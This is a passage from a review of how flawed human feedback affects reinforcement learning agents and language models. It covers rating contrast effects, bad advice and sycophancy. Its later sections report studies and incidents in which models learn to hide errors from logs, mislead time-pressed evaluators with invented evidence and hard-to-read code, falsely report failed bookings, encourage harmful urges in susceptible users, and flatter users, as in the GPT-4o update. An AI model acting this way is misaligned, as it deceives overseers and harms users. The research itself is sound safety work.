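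Ramesh and colleagues ran six experiments on Mechanical Turk with 150 people each, 900 in all. The main three used the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. Each person rated two clips of an agent playing, on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), without seeing the game score. The rating of interest was for the second clip, which always showed a moderately good player. In the first clip, one group watched a player that scored about 10% of what a top agent could reach, another watched a top player, and a control group watched another moderate player. The researchers used the control group's ratings of its first clip as the standard for a moderate player.

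In all three games, people rated the moderate player higher than this standard after a weak player and lower after a strong one. All six differences were statistically significant. Each game's comparison included between 99 and 115 people, after the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension check.

The other three experiments used Pong again. With the score on screen, people still overrated the moderate player after a weak one, but the drop in its ratings after a strong one was no longer significant (p = 0.07). The effect also appeared with a player from 60% of the way through training, but was not significant with one from 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the 80% player looked too much like the strong one for people to notice a contrast.

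An agent's performance goes up and down during training, so after an unusually good game, a sincere trainer may judge the next ordinary game too harshly, even if the agent has not got worse. COACH could tolerate this if the trainer marked down every action in a state by the same amount, but people in this study rated whole games, so the study can't show whether they would do that.

### Simulated trainers who grow stricter

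To estimate the damage, Ramesh and colleagues used a scripted trainer that multiplied the game's reward by a damping factor, which started at 1 and shrank towards 0 as the agent's best score rose. In Pong, where the agent also loses points, the trainer became harsher about mistakes as well.

The factor fell either linearly or exponentially. It changed once, halfway through training, or every 2 million steps, or at every new high score. With the undamped reward as a baseline, that made seven patterns. The agents trained for 10 million steps, and these are their average scores over the last million:

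| Damping | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Halfway, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Halfway, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
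| Every high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

In the worst cases, the score fell from 15.4 to −20.3 in Pong, close to the lowest possible, and from 24.2 to 0.3 in Breakout. The paper's headline figure of a loss of up to 98% comes from these results.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that frequent changes do the most harm and that rare ones affect performance only "minimally", but the scores don't support the second claim. A single exponential change halfway through training cut the Breakout score to 0.4 and the Beam Rider score by three quarters. Agents given a single linear change beat the baseline in every game, scoring 40.9 in Breakout and about twice the baseline in Beam Rider. How steeply the feedback fell seems to have mattered at least as much as how often it changed. A steeper fall wasn't always worse, though. When the feedback changed at every high score, the exponential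 version did better than the linear one in Pong and Space Invaders.

The agents were actor-critic agents with an ordinary critic, which learns to predict reward, and this may explain why a steep drop would hurt. If the critic predicts 10 and the trainer suddenly gives a tenth of the usual reward, even the best action scores 9 points below the prediction. The agent then makes that action less likely until the critic adjusts to the lower rewards. Mild damping might help by making late updates smaller and steadier. Ramesh and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they give these averages without a measure of spread, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

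The simulated trainers were also more extreme than the people in the rating experiments, who rated a player somewhat lower after seeing a better one and more generously after seeing a worse one. The simulated trainers never became more generous, because the damping depended on the agent's best score so far. So the 98% is not an estimate of how real trainers affect agents.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the feedback that 50 people gave in the GUIDE experiments. They found moments, at least 100 steps apart, when an agent was doing nearly the same thing but got very different ratings. Ji and Chen think people reward exploration at first and later expect results. Their examples fit that explanation, but fatigue or plain inconsistency could produce the same pattern.

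Ji and Chen's remedy is to compare two ratings only if the trainer gave them within about five seconds of each other. If a trainer has become 3 points stricter, both ratings are 3 points lower and the comparison doesn't change. They converted the ratings into these comparisons, treated very small differences as ties, and trained a reward model on them. With the 15 trainers who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way beat the original GUIDE agents in all three games, and performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the time limit. With all 50 trainers, the new agents did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game. Short windows can correct for slow drift, but not for ratings that are unreliable from one second to the next.

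### Trainers who fall silent, or look ahead

A trainer may also stop responding. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, train a chat program in 2000. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as changing the subject, introducing two people or starting a word game, and anyone present could reward or punish it. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

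Cobot learned what its keenest trainers wanted even though its average reward went down, which would normally mean that an agent is getting worse. One of these trainers, who gave feedback 594 times, liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot's policy for that person came to choose roll calls 99% of the time. As this happened, that person gave less and less feedback. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding the right behaviour, or even to punish an occasional mistake.

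They also noticed that users got bored, so a feature people loved when it was new could later irritate them. In that case the trainer really does want something different, and the agent should change its behaviour. A drop in reward can therefore mean that the agent has succeeded or that the trainer's tastes have changed, and the average reward doesn't show which.

How fast feedback tapers off depends partly on what the trainer can see. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris. People who saw a chart of the agent's scores gave 165% more feedback than a control group with no chart. People who saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty gave 390% more than the control group, and their feedback fell off much more slowly. But their agents ended up clearing 645 lines per game on average, against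 927 for the control group and 1,242 for the score-chart group, though these differences were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that people with the uncertainty chart were trying to shrink its bars instead of improving the agent's play, so steady feedback doesn't show that the trainer is helping.

Sometimes feedback increases during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot that learned by Q-learning, to bake a cake. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to taper off. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working, even though Sophie didn't react to it straight away. They were adjusting their feedback to how they thought Sophie learned, as well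 as to how well it was doing.

Trainers sometimes misunderstood how Sophie used rewards. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and the instructions described rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done. But 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray still on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up. Sophie's program treated these like any other reward. Many people stopped using object rewards when they saw no effect. All but one of the 18 still taught Sophie to bake the cake, so the misdirected rewards didn't do much lasting damage in this task.

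## What wrong or excessive action advice does to learning

A trainer can avoid loops of praise by leaving the reward alone and telling the agent which actions to take. This leaves the best policy for the task unchanged, and an agent that keeps exploring should eventually find it. But advice affects what the agent tries, and therefore what it learns about. Wrong advice leads the agent to make mistakes it might not have made alone. Even when the advice is right, an agent that receives it constantly gets little experience of anything else and may do badly when it has to act without help.

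### How three wrong labels can outweigh experience

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating a trainer's "right" or "wrong" as a statement about which action is best, with no reward attached. Suppose each label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

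C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For an action with three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this gives:

| Trainer's accuracy (C) | Probability that the action is right |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 |

Labels from a trainer who is right half the time carry no information, and approval from a trainer who is usually wrong is evidence that the action is wrong.

The agent rarely knows C, so it has to use an estimate. Suppose it assumes 0.9 and has two actions to choose from. Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action is best in each state, so approval of the worse action also counts against the better one. Three mistaken approvals favour the worse action by 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, so the labels alone would make the agent 99.9% sure of it, however unreliable the trainer really is. The agent then multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own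 experience. If experience favours the better action by 9 to 1, the combined odds are still 81 to 1 for the worse one. The agent will now try the better action about once in 82 choices, so it will be slow to collect the experience that could outweigh the labels.

The formula also treats every label as independent evidence. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that random noise corrupts some labels before they reach the agent. But a sincere trainer who misunderstands a situation will probably make the same mistake each time. The second and third labels then add no evidence, and the odds from the labels should have stayed at 9 to 1, just enough to cancel the agent's own experience. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

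Griffith and colleagues tested their method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a scripted trainer whose errors really were independent. They scored total reward on a scale where 0 is an agent learning alone and 1 is the maximum. When the trainer labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time, their agent scored −0.01 in Pac-Man, about level with the unaided agent. It had been given the true value of C. Three rival methods, which first turned the labels into numerical rewards, did worse:

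- Reward shaping scored −0.47.
- Adding a bonus for approved actions when choosing a move scored −0.33.
- Handing some of the choices over to the trainer's favourite action scored −2.87.

The paper's table swaps the accuracy and frequency settings for this condition, but the text and graphs show which is which. In Frogger, only the last method fell clearly below zero. The researchers had tuned the rival methods for a perfect trainer and kept the same settings, so these results mainly show the danger of trusting a trainer too much. With the trainer who was right 55% of the time, a bonus of zero worked best.

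Overestimating a trainer's accuracy can also be harmless. In another test, the trainer labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. Agents that assumed perfect accuracy learned faster than those that assumed the true 80%, and agents that assumed 55% got almost no benefit from the labels. Overestimating probably did no harm because correct labels soon outnumbered the mistakes. Griffith and colleagues warn that it is riskier when feedback is rare, since a wrong label may then go uncorrected for a long time.

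Cederborg and colleagues tried the method with 26 people, who labelled moves in videos of Pac-Man games. They set C at 0.7. Over 1,000 games on one board, agents averaged 426 points alone, 444 with a scripted trainer's labels and 462 with people's labels. On another board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The scripted trainer labelled moves by one strategy that always won, so it marked good moves that did not fit that strategy as wrong, while people accepted several ways of winning.

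### How accurate advice has to be

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) varied the accuracy and frequency of the trainer's advice, and the agent's obedience, meaning the probability that it follows a piece of advice. Their simulated robot had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. Some wrong moves, such as trying to pick up an object while already holding another, ended the attempt with a penalty.

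When a trainer advised on a quarter of the steps and was right 75% of the time, the agent did not do significantly better than when it learned alone. Results were still similar at 80% accuracy, but at 95% they were close to those with perfect advice. More advice from the trainer with 75% accuracy slightly reduced the reward. Perfect advice helped a great deal even when the agent followed only a quarter of it.

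A trainer whose advice is right three times out of four can help a beginner but hold back an agent that has nearly mastered the task. Suppose an agent follows such advice on a quarter of its steps. If it would otherwise choose correctly half the time, its accuracy rises from 50% to about 56%. If it has learned to choose correctly 99% of the time, its accuracy falls to 93%. In a task of 20 steps where any wrong move ends the attempt, that drop cuts its chance of success from 82% to 23%. This is one reason to fade advice out as the agent improves.

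Making an agent less obedient also helps protect it from bad advice. When the advice was poor, agents that followed a quarter of it did much better than agents that followed all of it, but full obedience was better when the advice was good. Ignoring advice at random reduces both the harm and the benefit because it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

A low probability of following advice protects an agent less if the advice has also changed its value estimates. Golivand and colleagues' agent follows stored advice with a set probability, which can fall during training. But the agent also raises the advised action's value above the alternatives, so it may choose that action even when it acts on its own estimates.

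### Mistakes that cluster

Someone who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend may give good advice in most positions and bad advice near the arm's limits. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz simulated trainers with similar gaps in their knowledge in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. An agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and its trainer gave correct feedback in some states and incorrect feedback in the rest.

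The proposed remedy, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), uses the environment reward to check the feedback. For each action and label, the program records the best total reward from any attempt that included them. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Trust in a "right" label equals the rescaled total, and trust in a "wrong" label equals 1 minus the rescaled total. The program keeps a label if trust is high, reverses it if trust is very low, and otherwise ignores it.

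For example, suppose the recorded totals range from 0 to 100, and the best attempt that included a criticised action earned 90. Trust in the criticism is then 0.1. One version of the program reversed labels with trust of 0.05 or below and kept those with 0.85 or above, so it would ignore this criticism, which falls between the two. The check is rough, because a pointless step can be part of a very good attempt.

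Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared policy shaping with REPaIR against ordinary policy shaping at ten fixed levels of trust. REPaIR did significantly better than all ten when feedback was correct in 40% of states, but when feedback was always correct, it did better than six and worse than three. They also added REPaIR to two other methods, and with perfect feedback it did worse than at least half of the fixed settings, presumably because it discarded good labels.

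With REPaIR, policy shaping beat learning alone when at least 60% of states had correct feedback. The paper reports no advantage below that level, so the filter seems better at limiting the damage from a bad trainer than at making that trainer useful. The filter also depends on a correct environment reward. In a test on a real robot, with an unreliable camera system as the trainer, the average result was better with REPaIR, but each method had only five runs and the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

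### What an agent misses when it always has help

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and all its value estimates start at 0. A trainer guides it perfectly along a ten-step route. With no discounting, the agent correctly learns that the advised first action is worth −10. It has never tried the other actions, so their estimates are still 0. When the trainer leaves, the agent prefers every action that the trainer steered it away from. It now has to do the exploring it skipped, while an agent that had spent the same time alone would already have done some of it.

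*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) found that agents with low initial value estimates benefited much more from advice than agents with high ones, which concentrated on untried actions and put off repeating the advised ones. Torrey and Taylor therefore used low estimates in their experiments.

Low estimates help the agent stay on the advised route, but they don't teach it what to do if it leaves that route. Such a gap can be large, as it was for one of Cruz and colleagues' trainers. These trainers were agents that had learned to clean the table by themselves. One, a specialist, nearly always took the shorter of two routes and earned an average reward of 0.11 per attempt, but it had never visited some of the states. Another, a generalist, had explored both routes and averaged about zero.

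The generalist's trainees learned faster and earned more than the specialist's, which did only slightly better than agents learning alone. The specialist could not give useful advice in states it did not know. The experiment used only one trainer of each kind, so the size of the difference may not be typical. Still, an agent that always follows advice along one route could end up with the same gaps as the specialist.

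*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* reports figures that may reflect this kind of dependence. An agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot, with only partial information about its state, scored about 2,500 points per attempt with guidance from another trained agent and about 1,400 without it. Some of the gap may be due to the guide's access to information that the agent could not observe. The paper also gives no score for an agent that trained without guidance, so the figures show how much the agent relied on help but not whether the help did harm.

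Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, warn that with too much advice an agent "never gets to know other alternatives". Torrey and Taylor also warn about excessive advice, but neither study tested unlimited advice, so there is less direct evidence of harm from too much correct advice than from wrong advice.

### Saving advice for the moments that matter

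Torrey and Taylor gave their trainers, which were also trained agents, a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice in a full-size Pac-Man maze. That is about half the number of moves in one well-played game, and the agents trained for 1,000 games. The simplest trainer used up its budget at the start. Others saved it for important states, where importance is the gap between the trainer's values for the best and worst actions:

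I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the best move is worth 300 and the worst 290, the importance is 10 and the choice hardly matters. If the worst move leads into a ghost and is worth 0, the importance is 300. Some trainers were more selective and advised only when the agent was about to make a mistake in an important state. Either the agent announced its next move or the trainer predicted it from the agent's past behaviour.

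To measure what the agents had learned, Torrey and Taylor paused training every few games and tested them without advice. Correcting announced mistakes generally worked best. Using the whole advice budget at the start helped some agents a lot, but it gave no significant benefit to agents with a more sophisticated description of the game. They tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which favors the methods that save advice.

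They also paired weak trainers, which averaged about 2,600 points, with agents that could reach 3,800. Advice aimed at mistakes still helped these agents, which went on to outperform their trainers. The weak trainers did best when they used their advice quickly, before the agents overtook them. No trainer did harm, but the advice budget was so small that even a weak trainer had little opportunity to hold an agent back.

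In Mountain Car, the trainers could give only 100 pieces of advice, and the results were broadly similar. Correcting mistakes and saving advice for important states tended to work slightly better than the other approaches. Predicting mistakes was less useful because the trainers predicted the agent's next move correctly only about half the time.

### Why uncertain advice can still help

Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, found that even quite uncertain advice usually helped. They used the same kind of frozen-lake task and uncertain ratings as in their 2025 study, on a lake of 144 squares, a fifth of which were holes. An agent with no advice collected a total reward of 607 over 10,000 attempts, with 1 point for each time it reached the goal. These were the averages over 30 runs when one person rated 10% or 5% of the squares:

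| Uncertainty | 10% of squares | 5% of squares | Initial chance of stepping into a marked hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 | 7,576 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 | 22% |

The last column follows from the paper's formula for combining advice with the agent's starting policy. It applies to a square next to one marked hole, with no other advised neighbours, where the chance would be 25% without advice.

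The column also helps explain why these results differ from those of Cruz and colleagues. Greater uncertainty made the advice weaker, but a hole was still marked as a hole. A trainer with 75% accuracy, by contrast, gives wrong advice a quarter of the time, and at full strength. Dagenais and David's results therefore support letting trainers say how sure they are, but don't show that an agent can tolerate confident mistakes. The researchers were also the advisers and knew how the method worked.

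They also tested pairs of advisers who each knew only part of the map. A rating was less certain the farther the adviser was from the square. Average totals ranged from 2,868 to 7,552, depending on how many squares the advisers rated and where they stood. This test is more realistic, but the advisers still had accurate information about nearby squares.

The timing of the advice matters too. The frozen-lake agent got its advice once and could then learn from thousands of attempts, while Cruz and colleagues' robot kept receiving advice as it learned. Without advice, the frozen-lake agent succeeded in only about 6% of its attempts, so a hint could help a lot.

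Moreira and colleagues' experiment suggests that an agent can recover from bad advice if the bad advice stops early. Eleven people, most with little exposure to AI, each gave 100 consecutive pieces of advice to a simulated robot arm that was learning to sort objects. Over the next 300 attempts, agents with human advice averaged a total reward of 590, compared with 370 for agents learning alone. One person began with wrong advice, and that person's agent earned less at first but still finished with a total of 561.

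### Advice from language models

Recent work has replaced the human trainer with a language model, which can give a lot of advice cheaply but is often wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) used a language model to write rules for solving small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and fetching a box. Some of the rules made the agent walk in circles or alternate between two actions.

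Kadkol and Wong first trained the agent on successful attempts that followed the rules. The agent tended to copy the mistakes in those attempts and then had to unlearn them. In their second method, the agent learned only which situations tended to lead to success. Every action in a situation started with the same value, so the agent had some idea of where to go but no preference for the moves the rules would have made. With both methods, the agent followed the rules on some of its exploratory moves, though less often as training went on.

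The test of the second method replaced one or two of the eight skills in a correct set of rules with random moves. Agents given these rules still learned faster than agents without advice. Random moves are a fairly mild error, though, because they are sometimes right and don't keep pushing the agent towards the same mistake. Rules that always sent the agent to the wrong place would be a harder test.

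An agent can also check advice before acting on it. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the decision to ask a language model for advice from the decision to follow it. The agent compares confidence bounds on each possible action's value before it follows a suggestion. Even in an unfamiliar state, it may not need to ask if every plausible estimate favours the same action.

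An agent may sometimes follow advice that it could have recognised as bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested language-model agents with helpful or malicious advisers. On average, the models gave negative values to the actions that malicious advisers recommended and positive values to those that helpful advisers recommended. Yet malicious advice reduced the performance of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, by 75% in web navigation, though by only 10% in merging code.

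## When trainers approve of what only looks right

A trainer who rates finished work can sincerely misjudge it in the same direction every time. Suppose an agent can answer a question in two ways. One answer is sound but plain, with a true value of 0.6, and trainers rate it 0.6 on average. The other is polished but wrong, with a true value of 0.3, but trainers rate it 0.8 because it reads well and they miss the mistake. The agent will learn from these ratings to prefer the wrong answer, even though every trainer rated honestly.

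Adding trainers doesn't help. Suppose individual ratings are normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.4. If one trainer rates each answer, the sound answer gets the higher rating about 36% of the time. If 25 trainers rate each answer and the program compares the averages, the sound answer wins only 4% of the time, because averaging reduces the random error, which was the only thing favouring the sound answer. If the trainers had been noisy but unbiased, and had rated the wrong answer 0.3 on average, going from one trainer to 25 would have raised the sound answer's chance from 70% to 99.6%.

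Looking for disagreement doesn't help either when trainers all fall for the same polished answer, because they agree with each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to a reward when simulated trainers disagree about it, or when the agent's own value estimates disagree. In grid tasks, this cut reward hacking (scoring well on a flawed reward while missing the real goal) by up to 93.6%. But the method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where there is more disagreement, so a program using it would treat these trainers' 0.8 as reliable. A hostile group could have given the same ratings, so the ratings don't show whether the trainers meant well.

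### How training magnifies a small bias

At first the agent may seldom give the polished wrong answer, say one time in ten. A simple way to use the ratings is to have the agent write several answers and keep the one with the highest rating. With a single answer, the average rating is 0.62 and the average true value is 0.57. With ten answers, there is a 65% chance that at least one is polished and wrong, and if so, a polished wrong answer is kept. The average rating rises to 0.73 while the average true value falls to 0.40, so anyone who watched only the ratings would think the agent was improving.

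Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in language models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, here in the form of preference comparisons.) They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Training usually pushes the model towards high reward while keeping it close to the original model. In the ideal case, for two answers whose rewards differ by a fixed gap, this gives

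new odds = old odds × exp(k × reward gap)

where k measures how hard the training pushes. In the example the gap is 0.2 and the old odds of the wrong answer are 1 to 9. With k = 10 the agent gives the wrong answer 45% of the time, and with k = 20 it does so 86% of the time. A model that never gave the wrong answer to begin with would be safe, because there would be nothing to multiply. A model that is already sure of the facts is therefore less at risk.

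The gap comes from comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. It depends on the average log-odds of trainers preferring agreement, which isn't the same as how often they prefer it. Suppose that in nine such pairs, 60% of trainers prefer the agreeing answer, and in a tenth pair 99% prefer the correction. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. The learned reward then favours correction on average, even though most trainers preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs. If training optimises the reward only weakly, this average determines whether the agent shifts towards agreement or correction. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction.

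Trainers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If the second reason matters much, the bias toward agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but didn't test it.

They measured the gap in reward between answers that went along with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it, using public reward models that other researchers had trained on preference data. For each question, they generated 64 answers of each kind. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-rated of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

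They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example it is 0.2, which cancels the gap and leaves the wrong answer at one in ten. But the program has to recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and an agent trained to earn reward may find kinds of agreement that the program misses.

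### When the trainer sees only part of what happened

A trainer can also be wrong because some of the evidence is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trainer who sees only part of what the agent does, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the attempt by its expected value under that belief. If the learning method assumes that the trainer saw everything, it will optimise for the trainer's estimate of a policy's value instead of its true value.

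In the simplest example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The trainer reads a log afterwards. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11, but if that step fails, the total is −4. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the trainer would rather know about it.

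Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows the drivers and then nothing, the trainer thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or that it hid a failure (worth −5). The trainer therefore values that log at −2, which is still better than the −4 for a visible failure. The three options compare like this:

| What the agent does | True value | Trainer's estimate |
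|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide its errors even though the trainer is wary enough to give even odds to a cover-up. In this example, honesty would be the agent's better strategy only if the trainer put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of damage. Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the trainer's estimate. The overestimate is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimate is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

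- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimate is larger and the trainer's estimate of the policy is higher.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimate is smaller and the true value of the policy is lower. The agent gives up real value to look as good as it is.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In the example, hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5.

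They prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must be present if the same events always produce the same log and the best-rated policy differs from the truly best one in both true value and estimated value. The trainer's estimate equals the true value plus the overestimate minus the underestimate. The best-rated policy has a higher estimate than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimate is larger (deceptive inflation), its underestimate is smaller (overjustification), or both.

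A more suspicious trainer can cause the second kind. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so that stopping after the drivers is best, and the trainer is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The trainer then values stopping at −4.4, trying CUDA with errors hidden at about −2.9, and trying it with errors visible at −2.5, which is also its true value. The agent therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because a visible failure shows the trainer that the agent hid nothing.

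More trainers reading the same log wouldn't fix either problem if they drew the same conclusions from it. Knowing what the trainer believes can help. Lang and colleagues gave a learning program the exact beliefs of a simulated trainer and tested it in four cases where the ordinary method failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the case in the table above, it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the ratings fit a reward function that highly valued success with errors hidden. With real trainers, the program would also have to find out what they believe.

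### Evaluators who had every reason to be careful

People can also miss a mistake in plain view, especially when short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The 35 evaluators of answers were experienced readers, and the 10 evaluators of programs were students who knew the programming language well. All earned more for correct judgments.

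Wen and colleagues trained the models on three rewards. Two were for the question task. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments in that task, and the other came from ChatbotArena, a website where the public compares the replies of two models. The programming reward checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after training:

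| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| ChatbotArena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Most evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

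After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of invented statistics. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which faulty programs now often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

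Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The learning algorithm therefore worked when the reward was right, which suggests that the reward caused the damage.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs written by a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

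The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. People with an afternoon for each program would presumably catch more errors, but people who rate a model's work at scale rarely have that long, so the time limits don't make the experiment unrealistic.

### What a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Users who press thumbs-up are usually reporting that they liked an answer, whereas paid evaluators at least try to judge whether it is correct. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on user ratings of this kind, with other language models playing the users. They repeatedly collected conversations, had the simulated users rate them, and trained the model towards the highly rated ones.

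In one scenario, a user asks for help booking a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This is the same kind of failure as the hidden installation failure. In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage these urges, although it behaved safely in almost every case at first.

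Most real users would probably not reward that encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of user. When only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. A bias that would barely show in an average over all users was therefore enough to seriously harm the people who had it.

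The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying about bookings and talked users out of making them, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. Models that had also received the extra safety examples sometimes scored better than before training, while still behaving badly with the users who rewarded bad behavior.

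Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and they admit that one of them was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from users' ratings, but not how often it would learn this from real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case with real users came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

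In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

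Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports results from training the same model without the ratings. The ratings had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. On OpenAI's account, much of the fault lay in how the company had combined them with the other changes.

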